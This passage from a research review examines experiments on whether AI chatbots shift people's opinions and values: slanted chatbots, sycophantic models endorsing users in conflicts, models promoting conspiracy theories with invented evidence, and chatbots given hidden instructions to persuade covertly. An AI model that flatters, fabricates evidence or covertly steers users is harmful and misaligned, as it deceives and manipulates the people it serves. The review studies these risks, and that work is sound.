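| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The numbers are average changes in percentage points of the budget. They probably don't reflect deep convictions, since the budget had no effect outside the game and almost half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion. But the task shows that a slanted chatbot can change how people weigh competing aims when they make a decision, even if the slant conflicts with their politics.

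In a second task, participants learned about obscure policies such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Their opinions again mostly moved with the chatbot's slant. On policies that liberals usually support, even the neutral chatbot moved people of both parties in a liberal direction. The neutral chatbot may have had a hidden slant, but about 80% of people began by asking what the policy was, so they may have come to like it because they learned what it was. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that learned about the policies in another way.

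About 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing it protected them. This is weak evidence by itself, because only about a hundred people noticed and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The warnings in the autocomplete experiment, which also failed to protect people, are stronger evidence because the researchers chose at random who received them. People who said they knew more than average about AI seemed slightly less affected, but only on some measures.

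Researchers had given all of these assistants their slant. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the slant models already have is enough to change people's opinions. The researchers first had 43 models answer political survey questions, then picked the most liberal and most conservative ones on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. In the experiment, 1,523 Americans discussed policy proposals with these models for three minutes at a time. When the models had only been told to stay on topic, they had no detectable effect on whether people supported a proposal. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. When the same models had instructions to argue for one side, the effect was 10.6 percentage points larger.

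This is good news about ordinary chatbots, at least on familiar political issues where people have already heard many arguments. It does not contradict the result on value priorities, because a person's interest in success could rise by half a point on a six-point scale without changing their answer to a yes-or-no question about gun control.

### Flattery after a quarrel

Commercial chatbots also tend to agree with their users too readily, without being told to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum's members had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

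The researchers asked 800 participants to recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half to a version that did not. Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1.0 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about 0.5 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

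In an experiment where 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply, the differences were about twice as large for belief in being in the right and three times as large for willingness to make amends. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total and reaches the same conclusion.

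It is less clear how much of the difference flattery caused. Both groups talked to a chatbot with special instructions, and no group thought about their conflict without AI. In the experiment with a single reply, the non-flattering chatbot agreed with the forum's verdict that the person was wrong. The difference between the groups therefore reflects both one chatbot making people more sure of themselves and the other making them less sure.

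These are changes in moral judgments and intentions, not necessarily in values. A person who refuses to apologise to a friend may value friendship as much as ever and just believe that the friend started it. Flattery is also poorly suited to the kind of rewriting that Armstrong imagined. Because it supports what the user already wants, it could strengthen someone's priorities but could hardly replace them with "anything else".

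### Describing oneself after a personal chat

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, tested whether talking to a chatbot changes how people see their own personalities. They had GPT-4o fill in a personality questionnaire, and asked participants to describe their own personalities before and after talking to it. They randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal or non-personal topics. After personal conversations, people's self-descriptions had moved towards the chatbot's questionnaire results. For instance, if the chatbot scored high on extraversion, people would tend to describe themselves as more outgoing than before.

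The alignment was greater in longer conversations, but the researchers did not assign the length, so people who were more open to the chatbot may have talked longer. Unlike the participants who gave advice to strangers, these participants also became more similar to one another. Personal topics plausibly matter because someone talking about their own life has to keep choosing words to describe themselves.

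Personality traits are different from values, so Nadia could come to see herself as more outgoing and still put achievement first. But people who see themselves differently may also choose different goals. Li and colleagues cite research in which people who consider themselves extraverted prefer careers with a lot of social contact. It is a separate question whether a shift after one conversation is large or lasting enough to affect such choices.

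### How a chatbot could shift priorities without arguing

A chatbot that recommends nothing still selects which considerations to mention. If Nadia asks for help with her decision, it might bring up the salary, the seniority of the job, her partner's wishes and her friends in the city, all of which are relevant. But if it then asks three questions about her career and one about her partner, she will spend most of the conversation on her career.

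The budget experiment supports this account. Fisher and colleagues analysed the conversations and found no significant difference in persuasion techniques between the slanted and neutral chatbots. All appealed to values, cited authorities and repeated themselves. The chatbots differed in which aspects of the budget they emphasised. For example, the conservative chatbot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness.

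To tell whether ordinary chatbots also select in one direction, we need to know what they usually bring up. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied this for Claude, which is developed by their employer, Anthropic. They took 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025, kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on interpretation than on facts, and used another Claude model to label the values in them. They defined a value more broadly than Schwartz does, as any normative consideration that seems to shape an answer.

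The most common labels were "helpfulness" and "professionalism", each in about 23% of these conversations, followed by "transparency", "clarity" and "thoroughness". These values describe good service, and hearing them is unlikely to change how anyone wants to live. The values expressed in advice on personal matters may have more influence. When users asked about relationships, for example, Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". To illustrate their method, Huang and colleagues describe a user who complains that their job doesn't suit them. If Claude suggested reshaping the role, they would label the value "personal agency", and if it suggested learning new skills, they would label it "professional growth".

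Agency and professional growth are close to self-direction and achievement, which are both personal values. If chatbots often give this kind of advice, that could explain why all three models moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues propose something similar. They cite research in which language models' answers reflect the priorities of Western, educated and rich populations, who value autonomy and achievement more than people elsewhere do. This is still a guess, because they compared the wording and meaning of the chats with the advice that people wrote, but did not measure how much the chats focused on personal and social considerations.

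Claude also often repeated values that users had expressed, and strongly resisted them in only 3% of conversations. Mirroring alone can't explain the shift towards personal focus, because participants leaned towards social values before they chatted.

A chatbot could affect people's priorities through the considerations it chooses to raise, which may make some values more salient, as lunch with an ambitious friend did for Nadia. This would explain why the shift faded by the next task, when people had a new dilemma to think about. It would also explain why liking the chatbot made no detectable difference, since a question about people's careers can remind them of their careers whether or not they trust it.

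Participants may also have adopted the chatbot's wording. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with their own chat and with someone else's chat about the same dilemma with the same model. The share of distinct content words in the advice that also appeared in the chat was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own chat. Participants were not copying, since the longest run of shared content words averaged fewer than two words. The overlap shows that they took something from the conversation into their advice. It does not show that this changed their priorities, because people who borrowed more words did not shift more.

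Since all participants wrote their advice before they rated the portraits, they may also have inferred their views from what they had written, much like the people who explained altered answers in the choice blindness experiments. Williams-Ceci offers this as one of three possible explanations for the autocomplete results. The other two are that people might adjust their stated attitude to avoid contradicting their essay, or that they might remember the AI's arguments best when they answer the questions. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. But the people who accepted no suggestions shifted too, so the shift can't depend on typing the AI's exact words.

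How someone can protect a decision depends on which explanation applies. If the chat only made Nadia's career more salient, she could wait until the next day to answer the firm. If she concluded from her own writing that her career comes first, waiting may not help, because she will still remember making the case herself.

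## What experiments on political and factual persuasion show about values

Most experiments on AI persuasion are about government policies or matters of fact. Some have tens of thousands of participants, so they measure the effect of a short conversation on people's opinions much more precisely than the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which only 150 people talked to a chatbot. But these experiments are only indirect evidence about values, because people can start to support a policy without caring about anything more or less than before.

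### Two routes to the same attitude

Psychologists often model an attitude as a sum over the consequences a person expects. For each consequence, they multiply how strongly the person believes it will follow by how important it is to them. This is the expectancy-value formula:

$$\text{attitude} = \sum_i \text{belief}_i \times \text{importance}_i$$

Suppose Nadia's city proposes a tax to pay for home care for old people. Other people's welfare has an importance of 6 to her, and her own prosperity has 8. Her beliefs run from −1, if she is certain of harm, to +1, if she is certain of a benefit. She half expects the tax to help other people (+0.5) and to hurt her own prosperity (−0.5), so she is slightly against it:

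$$0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 8 = -1$$

A chatbot now shows her evidence that convinces her the tax would help (+1). Her attitude becomes

$$1 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 8 = +2$$

Alternatively, the chatbot might leave her beliefs alone but make her care more about other people (9 instead of 6) and less about her prosperity (5 instead of 8):

$$0.5 \times 9 - 0.5 \times 5 = +2$$

A survey about the tax would record the same three-point change in both cases, but the two Nadias would differ about the job in the other city. Suppose she half expects the job to help her prosperity and hurt her partner. With her original weights, her attitude to the job is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = +1, and learning about home care doesn't change it. With the new weights, it drops to 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 9 = −2, and she will probably turn the job down.

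The formula is a simplification. A chatbot can also mention a consequence that Nadia had never considered, which adds a term to the sum without changing any weights. Or it can draw so much attention to one consequence that it counts for more until she thinks about something else. Still, the example shows why a change in values should also affect choices that the conversation didn't cover.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

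Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. They instructed 19 language models to persuade participants of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, close to the length Armstrong imagined. On average, the chatbots raised agreement by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

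Bigger models were only somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. By comparison, two versions of GPT-4o of the same size were 3.5 points apart because of their *post-training*, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves.

The researchers also tried their own post-training method, which used a second model trained to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the user's opinion most. This added 2.3 points for openly available models and 0.6 for commercial ones, and made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The largest improvement from any kind of post-training was 51%.

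Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. Telling the chatbot details such as a person's initial opinion, age and politics added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. This is evidence against the idea that an AI could do in a brief conversation what thought reform took months to do, by tailoring what it says to the person. However, these models had only a short profile of each participant, much less than a chatbot could learn from years of someone's private conversations.

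The choice of strategy mattered more. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points. Telling them to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, 27% more, and worked better than six other strategies. Two strategies that sound more relevant to values, deep canvassing and moral reframing (connecting a position to moral principles the listener already holds), did worse than the simple instruction.

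The poor result for deep canvassing is puzzling, because Kalla and Broockman found that canvassers changed attitudes to immigrants with personal stories but not with arguments alone. One explanation is that a chatbot has no personal experiences to share. Another is that a canvasser can present only a few facts, while the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts. Prejudice against a group may also respond to different methods than opinions on policy do.

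Across the whole study, versions of the chatbot that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between versions.

Many of these claims were false. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it had to concentrate on facts. When the researchers combined everything that increased persuasion, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed, and 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, though, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Perhaps models that try to produce as many facts as possible run out of accurate ones.

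### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

None of this shows whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. Humans or AI models tried to persuade 6,923 people, who were not told which they were talking to. In the first three experiments, these people discussed one of ten British policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were again instructed to provide information.

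The human side included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group raised agreement relative to a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI raised it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
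|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not make them significantly more persuasive. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

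The AI had an obvious advantage in speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to about the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In 2017 the commenter Han had doubted that being a computer would make an AI charismatic. This result partly supports that view, because at human speed the AI had no extra charm or insight that put it ahead of the best humans.

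The limit affected more than information, since people also enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood, though their ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far. The researchers had also instructed the models to rely on information, so it's not surprising that the models were less persuasive when they could provide less of it. But human persuaders who mostly used stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who mostly used facts. The AI's lead was also larger with people who knew little about the issue, as we would expect if it worked by informing them.

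Most of the effect wore off. When 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The remaining 1.9 points lasted too long to be politeness towards the researchers, but an AI would probably have to talk to people again to keep their support.

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or to a chatbot about something neutral. Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude increased them by 21.3 pence.

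This change in conduct does not require a change in values. Claude was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice, and someone who already cares about children will give more once they believe that the money helps. Facts may not have been the only cause, since participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions and getting them to commit. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated. If Claude had made people care more about children in general, we would expect some effect on the second donation.

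### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which presented evidence against that particular theory. Belief fell by about 20%. According to the magazine Reason, the effect lasted for at least two months. Until recently, many psychologists thought that conspiracy theories were hard to dislodge with facts because believing in them satisfies psychological needs. The experiment shows that some of these convictions were at least partly ordinary beliefs, which good evidence could change.

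The same method can also spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and had similar effects.

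The increase of 13.6 points equals 1.19 standard deviations, which would be enormous for social psychology. But the researchers chose people who were unsure, so the first ratings were all fairly close to the middle, with a standard deviation of only about 11 points. In a group with more varied opinions and a standard deviation of, say, 28 points, the same increase would be about 0.5 standard deviations. People who are unsure are presumably also easier to persuade than people with firm views.

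In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued in favour. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it. Even when it followed its instructions, its effect was only 64% of the unrestricted version's. The remaining effect shows that a chatbot can mislead people with true statements, for example by leaving out the context that would make a suspicious fact look innocent.

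In a fourth experiment, newer models had explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

After the experiment, participants who had talked to the promoting chatbot learned that it had misled them, and a second chatbot corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

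These reversals fit a change in beliefs better than a change in values. If the chatbot had made someone care more about security or independence, a list of its factual errors would not obviously undo that. But participants received the correction immediately, along with an admission that the first chatbot had deceived them. A correction may work less well after several weeks, or if the first chatbot can reply.

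Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people willing to publish a post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory increased this share by at most 9 points, and none of the increases were statistically significant, although three of the four models had raised belief a lot. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods is bad for their reputation. If so, the chatbot changed what people believed about the theory, but concern for their reputation still affected what they were willing to post.

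### When people hardly move

Not every experiment found large effects. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 Americans considered a controversial question, such as whether parents should track their children with GPS watches. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o that took the opposite side, while others read an opposing statement and could search the web. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after a debate with a standard chatbot, 0.93 with a personalised one, and 0.75 without a chatbot. The differences between the groups were not significant.

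The study by Jiang and colleagues is weaker evidence against AI persuasion than it appears. People in the control group also read arguments against their view, so the comparison only measures what the conversation added. A larger study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that talking to GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive, on a 100-point scale, than reading a message it wrote. On a five-point scale, this would be about 0.12 points, the same as the difference between the 0.87 and 0.75 that Jiang and colleagues found. With about 80 people per group, their study could not have reliably detected a difference that small. They also counted every change as positive, including changes away from the chatbot's position, so the two studies' figures are only roughly comparable.

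The chatbots also moved towards the user's position, by 1.2 points on average and by 1.5 points when they had personal information about the user. Someone who wants to use a chatbot to change a person's values would need one that doesn't change its own position after a few objections.

People may also resist less when they know they are talking to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Everyone talked to a language model, but some participants thought their partner was human. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind, because they think its opinion is fixed or that it can't have one.

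This could matter a great deal for values if, as some psychologists believe, people have few arguments ready to defend them. If a chatbot attacked a value they had always taken for granted, they would have little to say in reply and little desire to argue. But exercise times are a trivial topic, and people may well argue with a machine about something they care about. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations reduce belief whether or not people recognise their partner as an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants what they were talking to, so the AI's lead over the debaters does not depend on participants being told it was an AI.

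Labeling a message as AI-written can also make people more receptive to it because of what they assume about AI. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Zakary Tormala and Louise Lu in which people were more open to messages that opposed their views when the messages supposedly came from an AI. They considered the AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person.

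If this trust makes AI more persuasive, undermining it should help people resist. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who each held a misconception about economic policy. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their side made it less persuasive. Warnings had no such effect in the autocomplete experiments, perhaps because people have more reason to argue with an AI if they are told it is biased against their side than if they are told it may be biased in general. Such messages can also make people resist accurate corrections, as this one did.

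Costello and colleagues similarly found that people who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, in either direction, and that people who used it often changed theirs less. Political identification and religiosity made no reliable difference.

### One value, opposite conclusions

Persuaders often appeal to values without trying to change them. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) cites an experiment in which conservatives gave more support to left-wing economic policies when the message presented the policies in terms of patriotism, family and tradition. In the expectancy-value formula, such a message changes the belief that the policy would serve tradition and leaves the importance of tradition unchanged.

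In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans how much the US should spend on defence, on a scale from 1 to 8, before and after at least six exchanges with a chatbot. One chatbot argued for lower spending, another argued for higher spending, and a third was neutral. The researchers instructed the first two to appeal to fiscal conservatism, the wish to keep public finances sound, without naming it. The first could say that cuts reduce the deficit, and the second that a strong defence keeps the economy stable.

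Support for defence spending fell by 0.44 points with the first chatbot, rose by 0.18 with the second, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. The difference between the first chatbot and the neutral one was not significant. If the first two chatbots had worked by making people care more about sound finances, support should have moved in the same direction in both groups. It seems more likely that people came to different beliefs about which policy sound finances require.

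The researchers also asked about spending on schools, science, the environment, crime prevention and national security, and found no significant differences between the groups. The example of Nadia's tax and job suggests this kind of test, because someone who had started to care more about saving public money would probably want to save it elsewhere too. But the test is imperfect, because the chatbot that argued for cuts also suggested spending the money on education and health care. Wise and colleagues did not measure participants' values again either.

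They also report that chatbots can backfire by appealing to the wrong values, but there is little sign of this in their data. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot in favour of cuts, 34% ended up wanting more defence spending, compared with 26% of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot, a difference of three people. Among liberals, 11% reduced their support after talking to the chatbot in favour of higher spending, compared with 13% after talking to the neutral one.

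A study could test more directly whether a chatbot changes people's opinions of a policy by changing their beliefs about its consequences or by changing their values. Before and after the conversation, participants would rate how likely they think each consequence is and fill in Schwartz's values questionnaire. They would also give their opinion on a second issue that involves the same values but that the chatbot never mentions. If their beliefs changed but their questionnaire answers and opinions on the second issue did not, we could be fairly confident that the chatbot had not changed their values.

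Strongly moralised attitudes would be a harder test for an AI than most of the policies in these experiments. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes two experiments on immigration and on how schools should teach controversial subjects, in which a language model always argued against the participant's original opinion. All four versions of the AI's message changed attitudes. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that facts can change even charged beliefs that are central to a political group's identity. So people with strong feelings about an issue can still respond to information. But Republicans who become more confident in the vote count presumably already cared about fair elections, so the information changed their beliefs and not that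 value.

Some experiments study choices that are closer to people's goals. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment that compared GPT-4 with human persuaders on lifestyle choices such as going vegan. One of the main reasons GPT-4 succeeded was that it gave practical help, such as recommending specific vegan brands or universities. Someone who already feels bad about eating meat may decide to stop once it looks easy. Their new goal would then come from a concern for animals they already had.

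### If information does the work

If AI persuades people mainly by giving them information, its influence has a limit that is missing from Armstrong's scenario. Information can only lead people to conclusions that connect with something they already care about. A chatbot could convince Nadia that her partner would be happier in the new city, and she might then take the job for her partner's sake, but it could not make her stop caring about her partner by giving her information. An AI could rewrite someone's goals into "anything else" only if that person were open to another kind of influence.

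But this limit may hardly matter for a single decision. People care about so many things that a persuader can usually find one that supports the desired conclusion, as when the two chatbots both appealed to sound finances. An AI seeking someone's vote or money does not need to change their values if it can choose which facts they hear.

False beliefs could also change values indirectly over a longer period, if people adapt their values to their situation as Russo and colleagues suggest. If a chatbot persuaded someone that their neighbourhood was full of criminals, they might gradually come to care more about security, just as they would if it were true. Correcting the belief later might not reverse the change, because the person would already have formed new habits and friendships based on the fear. Experiments that measure opinions on one issue after a single conversation could not detect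 this kind of change.

Information may also not be the best way to change values directly. An AI can cite fewer facts about whether achievement matters more than friendship than about the effects of a tax, so it might lose much of its advantage over humans on questions about values. But the methods in these experiments were designed to change opinions on policy. A developer could instead use people's answers to a values questionnaire to train the model that chooses between replies, and it might learn to choose personal questions or stories over facts. We can learn little about how well such a chatbot would work from the failure of deep canvassing and moral reframing on policy issues, especially since even non-directive chatbots have briefly shifted people's value priorities.

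## Field experiments and evidence from everyday chatbot use

In laboratory experiments on persuasion, researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it, whereas everyday users talk to chatbots about whatever they like, sometimes for months, and can stop using one that lectures them. Evidence from everyday use therefore better shows how often people encounter persuasion, and what happens to those who talk to a chatbot for much longer than ten minutes.

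### Eight weeks of covert arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use with a typical laboratory conversation. The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search and voice like commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used the platform for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. The researchers paid each participant for every week with at least ten conversations.

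For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to wait until a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation and then add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. A control group of 1,106 people used the same chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 people also used it without the instructions, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

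| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
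| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The overt conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert arguments did. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. The shift of one percentage point had a margin of error of almost three points either way, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Why the covert chatbot achieved so little

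Most people in the covert group hardly encountered the arguments. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then gave all groups an economics news story and suggested economic topics for conversation, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention. Overall, basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. The average person had only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, so most people saw at most one or two short persuasive remarks over the eight weeks.

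The researchers estimate that the chatbot could have raised the topic in about 18 conversations per person, but it did so in only 11% of them.

Low exposure doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of encountering at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only the people who encountered an argument because of them, the average effect on those people was

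$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings also received more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but their opinions did not change more.

The most likely explanation is that a couple of sentences at the end of an answer about something else are not very persuasive. The same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, had larger effects in a separate experiment, where a single conversation shifted opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations respectively. Hidden instructions can also work if people discuss the topic at length. In an earlier test on the platform, the researchers paid people to talk about social media with a chatbot that covertly emphasised the benefits of social media. Afterwards, their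 attitudes towards it were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than those of people who talked to a balanced chatbot. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and was no longer detectable after nine weeks.

Part of the gap may come from timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the overt conversation immediately afterwards, while someone in the covert group might have seen their last argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the survey, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 among those who had one within a week. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, but the pattern is consistent with an effect that fades quickly. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. We therefore don't know how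 much of the overt effect lasted, or how much of it came from people giving the answer the chatbot was obviously arguing for.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to many everyday concerns, which should have made persuasion easier. About 4.5% of conversations on the platform were about everyday money and work topics, another 1.8% about economic problems, and only 0.04% about abortion. A chatbot with covert instructions about abortion would have had almost no chance to use them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

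A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more often or at greater length, but users might leave. Even with the restrained instructions, people in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it after the study. However, they sent about as many messages as the others during the eight weeks.

These obstacles matter a great deal for a company that wants to influence an election secretly, but less in Armstrong's scenario, where the person is already talking to the AI and keeps talking for ten minutes. The overt conversation is the better comparison for his scenario, and it had a considerable effect on opinions.

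### From a policy to values

As with the tax in Nadia's city, people can change their minds about basic income without changing their values. One of the three survey questions comes closer to measuring values, because it asks whether every citizen should have enough income to live on "whether or not they work". We expect people who prioritize universalism to agree with this more often than people who prioritize achievement. But the question is still about one policy, and people's answers also depend on what they believe the policy would cost.

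The small covert effect doesn't show that people's values are safe in everyday use either. A chatbot can only argue about basic income when a related topic comes up, but values are relevant to almost any personal question. If a company wanted its chatbot to make people care more about achievement, the chatbot could try whenever Nadia asked about a job offer, a holiday or a quarrel with her partner. It could say more about her career than about the other considerations, and she would probably find that harder to notice than a sudden remark about basic income.

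Independent auditors might notice a broad slant towards particular values more easily, because it would change the answers to many questions and give them more chances to detect it. Velez and colleagues make this point about political slant. It is also unclear whether many small pushes would add up. If each shift faded as quickly as the one Rahman and colleagues measured, Nadia would be back to her usual priorities by the next conversation.

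### Following a chatbot's advice

Trials of personal advice provide the closest evidence about people's goals, because researchers at least ask participants what they did in their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

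However, 59.5% of the control group said the same about their conversations. Many people evidently act on some suggestion even from a casual chat, or at least say they do, so the 75.6% figure is weak evidence of how much the chatbot influenced important decisions.

Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, and the researchers found no clear difference in how often people followed low-stakes and high-stakes advice. Personalisation had a small effect here too, as giving the chatbot personal information about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers later extended the trial to 6,474 people and three models. The Japanese news article *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動* (山下, 2026) reports that between 75% and 79% of people who discussed a problem followed the advice, compared with 55% of the control group.

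All of these figures are self-reports, and they don't show how much of the advice people followed. In *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025), the median participant followed 48% of the recommendations from a chatbot that helped people sleep better, compared with 37% for a simpler chatbot. Someone who ignored half of the suggestions could still truthfully say they had followed the chatbot's advice.

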